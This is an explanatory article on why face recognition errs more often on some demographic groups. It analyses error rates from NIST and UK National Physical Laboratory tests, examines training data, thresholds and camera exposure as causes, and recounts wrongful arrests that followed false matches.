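Who is at risk from a false positive also depends on how police use face recognition. When they search a database after a crime, a false positive can turn someone whose photograph is in the database into a suspect. In live recognition, where cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, the risk is usually to the passer-by, because an officer may stop them.

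### Small error rates in a large database

Each comparison with the wrong person avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons were independent, a search of N photographs would avoid one altogether with probability (1 − FMR)^N. Therefore

FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people whom police have detained, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of its search software. For a database of this size, the formula gives an FPIR of 1.9% if the false match rate is one in a billion, and 17.3% if it is one in a hundred million. Police forces run about 25,000 searches a month. If none of the people they sought were in the database, about 470 of those searches would return a wrong candidate at the lower rate and about 4,300 at the higher one.

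Two groups of people could have these two false match rates at a single threshold. The tenfold difference in false match rate would then become a ninefold difference in FPIR. If both false match rates were ten times higher, the FPIRs would be 17.3% and 85%, only a fivefold difference, because FPIR can't exceed 100%. Saying that a system errs "ten times more often" on one group therefore means little without the threshold and the database size.

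The formula is only approximate, because false matches are not independent. Some people get high similarity scores against many others. One of Mansfield's volunteers scored above 0.6 against five different people in the database, and Mansfield could not find out why. Most false candidates also belong to the same demographic group as the person sought, so the number of false matches depends on the mix of people in a database as well as its size.

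### What *Gender Shades* tested

The best-known study of the subject, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested gender classification rather than face recognition. Gender classification software labels a single face as male or female. It does not compare faces or use a match threshold, so its error rates are not false match rates.

"Gender Shades" tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. It rated each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types by its response to sunlight, and grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

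*Gender Shades* found that Microsoft's service mislabelled the gender of 20.8% of darker-skinned women, IBM's 34.7% and Face++'s 34.5%. For lighter-skinned men, the error rates were 0.0%, 0.3% and 0.8%. Darker skin alone did not account for the difference, since Face++ mislabelled only 0.7% of darker-skinned men. An average over all women, or over all darker-skinned people, would have hidden much of the problem. These results are strong evidence about the three gender classifiers in 2017, but they do not measure how often any system mistakes one person for another.

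### NIST's measurements

The largest tests of recognition itself come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets measurement standards. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs from US government collections, including police mugshots and visa applications. At a fixed threshold, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False non-match rates often differed by less than a factor of three, according to a copy of the summary published by Explore AI Ethics (2019).

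False matches were generally more common among African American and Asian people than among white people. In the mugshots, which were of good quality, false non-matches were least common for white and African American faces. In poorer photographs from border crossings, they were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

The ratios are large partly because false matches are rare. Suppose that the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average. About 3 in 100,000 pairs then score above it. If one group's scores are higher by half a standard deviation, its false match rate is seven times as high, and with a full standard deviation it is 43 times as high. A shift of half a standard deviation has less effect on a more common error, raising a rate of 1% to only about 3.4%. A hundredfold gap in false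 matches can therefore come from a moderate difference in how the network scores two groups.

NIST also tested database search, using 1.6 million FBI mugshots. False positives were more common for African American women (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*). But some algorithms did not have this gap, and those with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate.

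NIST has continued to test new algorithms and reports the results in a table, *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. It then measures the rate within groups by comparing good frontal portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. These comparisons are difficult because a young man is easier to mistake for another young man from his own region than for an old woman from elsewhere. They also resemble the most likely fraud at a border, where an impostor would choose the passport of someone who looked like him.

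That threshold might suit a passport gate, but not a search of a national database. At a false match rate of 0.00003, a search of 19 million photographs would return about 570 wrong candidates. Large searches therefore need much higher thresholds, where the gap between groups can be quite different.

### The algorithm behind the Police National Database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the most detailed public test of a police search system. The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested version 5.5 of the German company Cognitec's software, the version police use to search the national database. The Home Office published the results in December 2025.

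The testers had photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, most of them film and television extras and the rest police cadets. Of these, 111 described themselves as Black, 98 as Asian, 168 as white and 24 as being of mixed or other ethnicity. Each volunteer had a custody-style portrait and less formal pictures, including selfies and outdoor snapshots. The testers searched for these people in a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 of each sex from each of the three main ethnic groups. They ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's portrait in the database and 3,914 without it.

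Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Differences between groups appeared once the testers applied a threshold.

| Match threshold | Right person returned, all groups | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black men | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
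| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, a search for a Black person who was not in the database was about 140 times as likely to return a wrong candidate as a search for a white person. That ratio is imprecise because the white rate, 0.04%, has a standard error of 0.04%, as one would expect if a single volunteer had caused all the errors in that group. One more such volunteer would have roughly halved the ratio. The gap itself is not in doubt, since the Black rate was 5.5% with a standard error of 1.5%, and chance would produce such a difference less than once in a thousand tests. The ratio fell to about 10 at 0.75 and about 4 at 0.70, even though far more Black people were falsely matched at those settings.

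At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it missed more people who were in the database. It found 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of white and 86.9% of Black volunteers, but only 83.0% of Black men. The stricter threshold therefore replaced a gap between groups in false matches with a gap in missed matches, which usually do less harm to the person in the photograph.

The police probably use a threshold towards the lower end of the table. The Home Office does not give the figure, but says that at the police setting the software finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. In the test, that required a threshold of about 0.80 or below. Police forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

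The test's rates do not apply directly to the national database, which is about a hundred times larger and has a different mix of people. If the mix and the quality of the photographs were the same, the overall FPIR of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19%. The laboratory balanced its database so that differences between groups would reflect the algorithm, but the mix in a real custody database depends on whom the police arrest.

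Mansfield's earlier results suggest that changing the watchlist can reverse the order of the groups' false alert rates, even with the same algorithm and threshold. He estimated the rates for two watchlists whose composition followed local arrest figures, using a more lenient threshold than the NEC software's default. On a London list of 10,000 people, the estimate was 1 in 920 for Black women and 1 in 5,800 for white men. On a South Wales list of 1,000, white men had the highest rate of any group, at 1 in 32,000, while the rate for Black women was below 1 in 100,000. These estimates rest on few false matches.

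The choice of whom to search for also affects who is wrongly listed. The National Physical Laboratory reweighted its searches to match national arrest figures, in which white men made up 69% of arrests among the six groups tested and Black women 1%. At a threshold of 0.70, white men were 29% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and Black women 9%. Black women's share of these wrong candidates was therefore nine times their share of arrests.

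### Ethnicity is not skin tone

Of these studies, only *Gender Shades* measured skin tone. In its 2019 study, NIST knew people's race for the mugshots but only their country of birth for the other photographs. It limited its comparison of those photographs to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, so that birthplace would be a reasonable stand-in for race. NIST also used country of birth to approximate ethnicity in slides on its database-search tests. The National Physical Laboratory used self-reported ethnicity, and a category such as "Asian" in its tests covers people with quite different skin tones.

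News reports often blur the distinction between race and skin tone. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says the Cognitec test found higher error rates for people "with darker skin" and for older people. But the laboratory did not record skin tone, and volunteers aged 42 and over had the lowest false positive rate of any age group, at 0.1%. The results also do not follow a simple scale from light to dark skin. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.3% for Asian men but 0.4% for Black men. Skin tone may contribute to the gap between Black and white people, but these tests cannot separate its effect from those of face shape, sex, age or other differences between the groups.

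### Live recognition from NEC and Corsight

Mansfield's test of the NEC software used largely the same volunteers. The software ranked the right person first every time when it searched still photographs without a threshold. Mansfield also replayed video of the volunteers walking past police cameras and compared their faces with about 178,000 custody photographs. At the default threshold of 0.60, with relaxed detection settings, the software recognised 89% of passes by people on the watchlist. It gave a false alert on 0.30% of passes by people who were not on it.

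Seven volunteers had false alerts at that setting, three of them Black, four Asian and none white, which was too few to establish a difference between groups. At a lower threshold of 0.56, 22 Black, 8 Asian and 3 white volunteers had false alerts. That is about one in five of the Black volunteers and fewer than one in fifty of the white ones. Mansfield recommended that police use 0.60 or above.

The pattern recurred with software from the Israeli company Corsight. For *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory replayed the same video against 180,000 photographs. At a threshold of 50, Black women had false alerts on 2.67% of passes and white people had none. Police watchlists are much smaller, so the laboratory reduced the rates in proportion. With 18,000 people on the watchlist, it expected false alerts on about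 1 in 375 passes by Black women, well above the 1 in 1,000 that police guidance suggests as a limit. The laboratory judged the software not equitable at that setting, though it passed with a watchlist of 1,800.

At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software counted as equitable under the laboratory's rules with both watchlists, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Only three people, an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man, triggered the seven false alerts, which is too few people to show that the groups have equal rates. A smaller trial would have made the software more likely to pass. A police summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, lists 50 among the thresholds examined but gives findings only for 55 and 63.

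For people on the watchlist, the Corsight software showed no sign of doing worse on Black faces. At 55 it recognised Black men on 94% of passes and white men on 86%, the highest and lowest rates of any group, although chance could explain the difference. Rates varied slightly more by day of filming, from 84% to 93%, than by ethnicity or sex. All five days were bright and sunny, so neither live test measured how well the software recognises dark skin in poor light.

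### How much of the gap the best systems have closed

Software from the French company Idemia had the strongest result. The Home Office chose it for a new national matching service, according to a second Home Office *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeated the 3,513 and 3,914 searches from the Cognitec test. The correct match always scored at least 3,981 when the right person was in the database, and the best wrong candidate never scored above 3,051 when the person was absent. With any threshold between those two scores, the software made no errors for any group.

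An algorithm must make some errors before its error rates can be compared across groups, so the rows below use lenient thresholds that give each algorithm an overall FPIR of between 2% and 3%. The Corsight figures come from video and the others from still photographs.

| Algorithm | Threshold | FPIR, all groups | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
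| Cognitec 5.5 | 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Corsight Apollo 4 | 40 | 2.9% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 10.2% |
| Idemia | 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |

The error rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for white people with Cognitec, 23 times with Corsight and 1.6 times with Idemia. Idemia's differences at this setting were small enough that they could be due to chance. Most of the disparity in the older police software is therefore specific to that software. Cognitec's marketing manager told Biometric Update that later versions have significantly reduced bias, but the laboratory tested only version 5.5, the version in use.

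Some of the gap remained in Idemia's scores. At a threshold of 7,727, far stricter than necessary, the software found 95.2% of white volunteers, 92.5% of Black volunteers, and 90.2% of Black women. These differences do no harm unless the scores for right and wrong matches overlap, which is more likely with a larger database or worse photographs.

Even if all 3,914 searches were independent, finding no false positives is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. At that rate, a search of 19 million photographs, a hundred times as many as in the test, would return a wrong candidate about 8% of the time. A threshold near 3,500 would leave some margin, but the test doesn't show how much would remain in a database that large.

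The test photographs were also easier to match than those police often use. Mansfield explains that the photographers generally retook pictures that were blurred or showed closed eyes, and took each volunteer's pictures within a day or two of the reference portrait. Police often compare a frame of CCTV or doorbell footage with a custody photograph that may be years old. The best algorithm tested made no errors on Black or white faces when the photographs were clear and recent and the threshold was well chosen. None of these tests measured how much more often algorithms err on dark faces when dim or blurred footage is searched against millions of old photographs.

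## Why does face recognition err more often on dark-skinned faces?

The usual explanation is that developers trained their networks mostly on white faces. *Why Racial Bias is Prevalent in Facial Recognition Technology*, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, calls a lack of diversity in the training images the "cardinal factor". Experiments support part of this explanation, but training on equal numbers of faces from each group has not made networks equally accurate, and cameras cause some of the errors before any network compares two faces. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of experiments at two American universities, points out that NIST's 2019 study measured the gap but did not investigate its causes.

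False matches and missed matches probably have different causes. NIST links missed matches closely to poor photographs, such as an under-exposed picture of a dark-skinned person or an over-exposed picture of a fair-skinned one. The rate of false matches differs between groups even in good photographs, because an algorithm can give pairs of different people in one group higher similarity scores than such pairs in another. According to NIST, training an algorithm on too few images of a group can cause this difference.

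### How a group's faces become crowded together

Suppose a training set contains 95 white people and 5 Black people. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of different people, 4,465 contain two white people and only 10 contain two Black people. So although Black people make up 5% of the training set, pairs of Black people make up only 0.2% of the pairs that the network has to separate. In the 475 mixed pairs, the network can lower its loss by using a feature that differs between the groups, such as skin tone, but that feature is little help in telling apart two people with similar skin tones.

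A network trained this way may learn features that distinguish white faces well and Black faces poorly. The embeddings of different Black people then lie close together, so more of their similarity scores exceed the match threshold. Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012) made a similar argument about an older kind of algorithm in *Face Recognition Performance*. If its developers trained it mainly on white faces, it might discard information that would help tell Black faces apart.

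### Experiments that changed the training faces

Klare and colleagues tested the argument on 102,942 mugshots from a Florida sheriff's office. They trained one algorithm several times, each time on one racial group or on a mixture of groups. The Black and white training sets each had about 8,000 people, according to a presentation by Klare, Klontz and Burge (2012). Training only on Black people improved accuracy on Black faces by about 5% over training only on white or only on Hispanic people, and by nearly 2% over training on the mixture. But the algorithm trained on the mixture was less accurate on Black faces than on white ones.

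Three commercial programs also did worst on Black faces, as did two simple, untrained algorithms that compared patterns of light and dark. Klare and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that Black faces are inherently harder to recognise. The two untrained algorithms relied on commercial software to find the eyes and line up each face, so its errors could have made their results worse. If the photographs of Black people were poorer, that would also have lowered every algorithm's score.

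Klare and colleagues recount that in a 2006 NIST test, algorithms from East Asia did better on Asian faces than Western algorithms did, while Western algorithms did better on white faces. Because the gap depended on where the algorithm came from, it cannot be explained by one group's faces alone being harder for any computer to tell apart. The likely reason is that developers in the two regions trained on different faces. *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* notes that training databases differ in how well they represent each demographic group. But the developers may have differed in other ways too, so the comparison is weaker evidence than retraining a single algorithm.

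Many recent experiments use photographs that Wang and colleagues assembled. Their training set contains photographs of 7,000 people from each of four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Their test set, Racial Faces in the Wild, has 6,000 pairs of photographs per group. According to *Frequency Matters* (2025), half of the pairs show the same person and half show two people from the same group, so guessing would score 50%.

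*Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on one racial group at a time and then on 85 mixtures of two or more groups. The table gives results for ArcFace, a widely used training method. Each single-group network was trained on 7,000 people, and the networks in the last two rows were trained on 5,000 people with 18 photographs each.

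| Training faces | Accuracy, African | Accuracy, Asian | Accuracy, Caucasian | Accuracy, Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African only | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian only | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian only | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Indian only | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| 25% from each group | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| 40% African, 20% from each other group | 74.5% | 71.9% | 80.3% | 75.6% |

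The network trained on Caucasian faces was 17.6 percentage points less accurate on African faces than on Caucasian ones, while the network trained on African faces was 3.1 points more accurate on African faces. The same test was used for both, so the difference must come from the training set. This is the best evidence that the choice of training faces can create a gap or reverse it.

When the training set had equal shares of the four racial groups, accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on African faces than on Caucasian ones. Raising the African share to 40% narrowed the gap to 5.8 points and slightly raised average accuracy. Gwilliam and colleagues conclude that a balanced training set is neither necessary nor sufficient for balanced results. They measure imbalance by the variance in accuracy across the four groups, which fell from 13.5 with equal shares to 8.2 with 30% African faces.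 Some of that drop is probably due to chance, because mixtures with 28% African faces had variances from 9.3 to 12.2.

Training sets with the same number of people can also differ in their photographs. The network trained on Asian faces was less accurate on Asian faces than the networks trained on the same number of African or Caucasian people. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in the training photographs than in the test photographs, which may have contributed to the lower accuracy. They also added 12,500 photographs of one group to a balanced set, either as extra pictures of people already in it or as pictures of new people. The extra pictures nearly always raised accuracy more. When they were of Caucasian people, accuracy on African and Caucasian faces rose by almost the same amount.

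They also measured crowding directly, as the average distance between each face's embedding and its group's average embedding. Caucasian faces were generally the most spread out, as expected if crowding causes errors, but African faces were fairly spread out too. This distance corresponded only roughly to accuracy, so crowding around a group's average probably explains only part of the gap.

These networks were far less accurate than current commercial systems. The labels in Wang's data are also imperfect. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) corrected the records of a few people listed under more than one ethnicity in the test set. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a new Brazilian test set, uses people's own descriptions of their race or colour instead.

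A network trained on far more white people than Black people can still tell Black people apart at least as well as white people. Krishnapriya (2019), in *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, studied a network whose training set contained an estimated five to six white people for every African American. The network separated same-person scores from different-person scores at least as well for African Americans as for white people, according to an extract in Identity Week's *study urges reappraisal of alleged racial bias in face recognition*.

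### One threshold for two groups

Even when a network separates the scores equally well for both groups, a shared threshold can produce unequal error rates. The usual measure of separation is d-prime:

d′ = (average same-person score − average different-person score) / √((variance of same-person scores + variance of different-person scores) / 2)

Suppose that different-person scores average 0 for white people and 0.5 for Black people, and that same-person scores average 6 and 6.5. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 6 for both groups. With a threshold of 4 for everyone, the half-point shift again makes the false match rate about seven times as high for Black people, but the system misses only 0.6% of their true matches, compared with 2.3% for white people. Raising the threshold to 4.5 for Black people alone would make both error rates the same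 for the two groups.

The example follows a pattern in real scores. *Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race* tested two networks at a fixed threshold and found more false matches among African Americans and more missed matches among white people. This is why Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues, in *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*, distinguish causes in the data and the algorithm from the user's choices, such as the threshold. These choices determine how much harm a shift in scores does, but they do not cause the shift. Setting a separate threshold for each racial group would require sorting everyone by race before comparing their faces.

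A simple shift in scores cannot explain every algorithm's results. In the British test of Cognitec's police software, Black volunteers had more false matches than white volunteers at lenient thresholds and more missed matches at the strictest threshold. If all their scores had been higher, they would have had fewer missed matches. The software therefore separated the scores of matching and non-matching faces less well for Black people, and no choice of thresholds could have fully corrected that.

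### Dark skin and the camera

A camera records the light a face reflects, and dark skin reflects less. If the camera sets its exposure for the whole scene, a bright wall behind a dark-skinned person can leave the face under-exposed. Suppose a camera records brightness from 0 to 255, in proportion to the light, and a light cheek registers 160 and a dark one 30. A shallow fold that reflects 10% less light than the skin around it is 16 levels darker than that skin on the light cheek but only 3 levels darker on the dark one. Random sensor variation of two or three levels could hide the fold on the dark cheek. Brightening the picture later would amplify that variation along with the fold, whereas more light or a longer exposure would make the fold easier to distinguish from the variation.

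In 2019, Cook and colleagues tested one recognition algorithm with 11 different camera systems. Sirotin (2021), one of the researchers, reported that similarity scores between images of the same person were higher for people with lighter faces, and that the lightness of the face predicted the scores better than race did. The strength of the effect varied between camera systems. Because the algorithm stayed the same, this variation suggests that the effect depends on how the cameras capture faces.

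Later tests by the same group, for the US Department of Homeland Security, measured skin tone on volunteers' temples with a calibrated colour meter. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) reports that skin tone affected performance in 85 of 158 combinations of camera system and algorithm. Skin tone was related to similarity scores for two images of the same person among Black volunteers but not among white ones. The commercial cameras often over-exposed or under-exposed faces or reproduced their colour badly. The other 73 combinations showed no effect of skin tone, so choosing a suitable camera and algorithm can probably avoid most of it.

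A system can also fail to find a dark-skinned face at all. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) had 624 volunteers use two automated kiosks intended for travellers. One kiosk failed to get usable pictures of two volunteers, and the other failed with 44. For a person of average age with no glasses or head covering, a statistical model estimated the second kiosk's failure rate at 8.0% for the darkest skin in the sample and 0.45% for the lightest. Once the model included skin lightness, adding race did not improve its predictions enough to justify including it.

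The researchers then ran three freely available face detectors on the first kiosk's pictures. The oldest type, which the second kiosk used, missed 8.4% of the faces. Another older detector missed 4.0%, and a newer neural network missed none. For the oldest type, the estimated miss rate rose from 0.3% for the lightest skin to 24.3% for the darkest. On carefully posed pictures of the same volunteers, none of the three detectors missed more than 0.32%.

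A better picture or a better detector alone was therefore enough to remove nearly all the failures. The newer network found every face in the kiosk pictures, so the older detectors' failures on them were not due to information lost at the sensor. The experiment is less informative about recognition, which needs finer detail than detection. Skin lightness and race are closely related, so dropping race from the model does not prove that race had no effect.

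Exposure also affects false matches. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) sorted photographs from a controlled operational setting by the brightness of the facial skin. Photographs of two different people were more likely to match when both faces looked dark or both looked very bright than when both fell in the middle range. Only 24% of the photographs of African American men and 28% of those of African American women were in that range. Adjusting the lights for each person could therefore reduce false matches without changing the network.

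Better photographs do not remove the whole difference. Krishnapriya checked the pictures against international passport-photo standards and found that a smaller share of one group's pictures met them. Removing the pictures that fell short mainly eliminated unusually low similarity scores between pictures of the same person, which cause missed matches. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* concludes that differences in image quality do not explain why the groups' score distributions differ.

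### Skin tone apart from race

Krishnapriya and colleagues studied only African American men, using a research collection of mugshots, to separate skin tone from the other differences between Black and white people. They compared pairs of different men whose similarity scores were just high enough to match, at a threshold that gives one false match in 10,000, with pairs whose scores were near the middle of the range. If dark skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs should have contained more dark faces.

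Three observers rated the skin tone of each face from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). For both networks tested, the ratings were almost the same in the high-scoring and ordinary pairs. In each set, V was the most common rating, followed by IV, VI and III. A second study, *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021), corrected the colours using the grey background of each mugshot and added an automatic measure of skin tone. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reports that the corrected ratings again differed little between the two kinds of pair.

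The correction was necessary because photographs can misrepresent skin tone. The automatic measure first placed most of one African American man's 150 pictures in the three lightest categories, partly because of bright reflections on his forehead, nose and cheeks. After correction, most fell between categories III and V.

These results are evidence against skin tone as a direct cause of false matches, but the comparison included almost no faces rated I or II and no women. It also did not test missed matches, for which Cook and colleagues had found an effect of skin lightness. Its results are harder to reconcile with the finding that under-exposed pairs match too often. One possible explanation is that a face's brightness in a picture depends on the lighting as well as the skin, so pictures of two men with the same skin tone can look quite different.

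### Hair, make-up, face shape and age

The best evidence about hairstyle comes from comparisons of men and women. Albiero and colleagues measured how much of each cropped picture showed the face rather than hair or background. In the mugshots, the face filled 25% to 45% of the picture for most women and 45% to 70% for most men. They then masked the pictures to leave a similar area visible and paired each woman's picture with a man's that showed about the same parts of the face. Among African American and white people, women's missed-match rate fell to the men's level or slightly below it.

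False matches remained more common among women. When the researchers grouped the embeddings by distance, different women fell into the same cluster sooner than different men did, and this difference was greatest among African Americans. This fits the British tests, in which Black women had many more false matches than Black men, but it doesn't explain why the network placed Black women's faces so close together. Hairstyles vary between racial groups and between the sexes, but these experiments didn't test whether hair explains the gap between Black and white people.

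Face shape had no clear effect in a related set of experiments. Matching men and women on variation in face height, or on the ratio of face width to height, did not remove the difference between their scores, and wider faces did not score differently from narrower ones. These experiments tested explanations for the gap between the sexes, so they cannot rule out an effect of face shape on the gap between races. Klare and colleagues suggested that make-up causes pictures of the same woman to vary more, but did not test this.

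The racial difference can reverse with age. According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Howard and colleagues found that among men under 40, African Americans had more false matches than whites, but among men aged 40 or over, they had fewer. If a study's Black and white volunteers differ in age, researchers could therefore mistake an effect of age for one of race.

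### Network design and newer models

Changing the loss function used to train a network can greatly reduce its errors without making error rates equal across groups. Albiero and colleagues trained the same type of network on the same photographs with different loss functions. With a standard loss, the network recognised 94.8% of same-person pairs of African American men and 83.2% of those of African American women, at a false match rate of 0.001%. With a loss that enforces a wider margin between different people, these figures rose to 99.93% and 99.70%. The gap shrank from about 12 percentage points to 0.2, but the network still missed more matches for women than for men, about three times as many with the first loss and four times as many with the second, as a share of each group's pairs.

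Gwilliam and colleagues tested four training methods on networks with the same basic design. The choice of training faces mattered more than the method. Networks trained on Caucasian faces scored between 66.7% and 71.5% on African faces, while those trained on African faces scored between 73.7% and 85.5%. They did not test whether a different design would help more.

The gap also appears in general-purpose models that accept both pictures and text. *Face-Human-Bench* (2025) tested three such models on pairs of photographs from Racial Faces in the Wild. All three were most accurate on Caucasian faces and least accurate on African faces. InternVL-Chat-v1.5, for example, scored 76.6% on Caucasian faces and 60.8% on African faces. The benchmark did not vary the training data, photographs or model design, so it cannot show what causes the gap.

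### Is skin tone a shortcut?

Of the five faults that people confuse with overfitting, under-representation has the strongest experimental support as a cause of false matches, because changing which faces a network trained on changed which group it recognised best. For missed faces and missed matches, the stronger evidence points to poor image capture combined with algorithms that handle it badly. Information lost at the sensor explains only part of these misses, since a newer detector found every face in pictures where an older one failed. An unsuitable threshold, which is a fault in how people use the output, can greatly increase the harm from either problem.

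Some networks may also have overfitted within a group, but these experiments cannot show whether they did, because they compared the groups only on new faces, not on the training faces.

None of these studies shows that skin tone acts as a shortcut. The closest evidence is that two strangers were less likely to match when their faces differed strongly in brightness than when both faces were of medium brightness. This would fit a network that used brightness as a clue to identity. But skin tone is partly a legitimate clue, since a photo of a very dark-skinned person and a photo of a very light-skinned person rarely show the same person, and the study did not separate skin tone from lighting. A direct test would change the skin tone in a photograph without changing the face shape, hair or lighting, and measure whether pairs of strangers began to match.

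## What happened when police and shops acted on wrong face matches?

A wrong face match does harm only when people act on it. In the United States, police have wrongly arrested at least 16 people because of a face match. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project at New York University's law school gave that count in September 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Most of the people in the known cases are Black, but some are white. In many cases, police could easily have found evidence that cleared the suspect.

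### From a photograph to an arrest warrant

The arrest of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, shows every stage at which a wrong candidate can become a suspect. Dillon is white, so his case is not evidence about face recognition errors on dark skin. He sued in June 2026 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives his side in detail, and the defendants can still contest it.

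In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. A police officer photographed the restaurant's security footage with his phone as it played on a computer screen, rather than copying it. In his pictures, the man's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant in the Jacksonville sheriff's office then ran a face search, apparently on those pictures. The state system his office uses held more than 38.5 million mugshots and driving licence photographs in 2022.

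At most one of the candidates from such a search can be the offender, and if the offender is not in the database, all of them are wrong. Suppose that only one in ten million pairs of different people would score as high as the top candidate. A database of 38.5 million photographs would still contain about four people other than the offender with scores that high. The officer would have five strong candidates if the offender were also in the database and four if not, and could not tell from the scores which was the case.

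The sergeant reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features," according to the investigating officer's notes. That figure is a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the man in the footage. The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not say how many other candidates the search had returned, how they had scored, or how poor the search image was. The state system runs algorithms from Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Idemia's software made no errors at a well-chosen threshold in the British tests, but those tests used clear, recent portraits and possibly a different version of the software.

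The investigating officer now had Dillon's name, but several facts did not fit him. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer. Dillon told the officer by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that a scar ran from his hairline to his nose. Licence-plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around that date. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) points out that the suspect had apparently ordered his food online, so the restaurant may have held his contact and payment details. According to the complaint, police never asked for them.

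Instead, police showed the manager six photographs, one of them of Dillon. She picked him and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Her choice did not independently confirm the match, because the search had returned Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the footage, and police had chosen the other five for their resemblance to Dillon. He was therefore likely to look most like the man she remembered, whether or not he was guilty.

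An example with invented numbers shows how much this weakens a line-up. Suppose a witness would pick the real offender 80% of the time, and an innocent suspect found through a car registration 10% of the time. If the witness picks the suspect, the odds that he is guilty are multiplied by eight. If police had instead found the innocent suspect by searching millions of faces for a lookalike, the witness might pick him 60% of the time, and the same choice would multiply the odds by only 1.3. The ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests by July 2026, and in more than half of them a witness had picked the wrong person from photographs that included the software's candidate.

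The officer's warrant application left out Dillon's denial, the licence-plate search and the quality of the image, so the judge could not weigh them. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charge in October, after he supplied text messages indicating that he had been at work that day.

### Arrests in Detroit, New Jersey and New York

Robert Williams, a Black man, was the first person in the United States whose wrongful arrest over a face match became widely known. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 for a theft from a watch shop more than a year earlier. Digital Trends reported that Michigan State Police had run an image from the shop's cameras through face recognition software, which returned his driving licence photograph. A photo line-up then seemed to confirm the match. Williams had been driving home from work at the time of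 the theft. He spent 30 hours in custody. According to TechYes, the ACLU called the search image "woefully substandard", and the police department admitted to "sloppy investigative work".

Detroit police had made a similar mistake six months earlier, when they arrested Michael Oliver, a 25-year-old Black man, after a face match and a line-up (ACLU, 2020). Oliver's arms were covered in tattoos, an obvious difference from the man in the picture.

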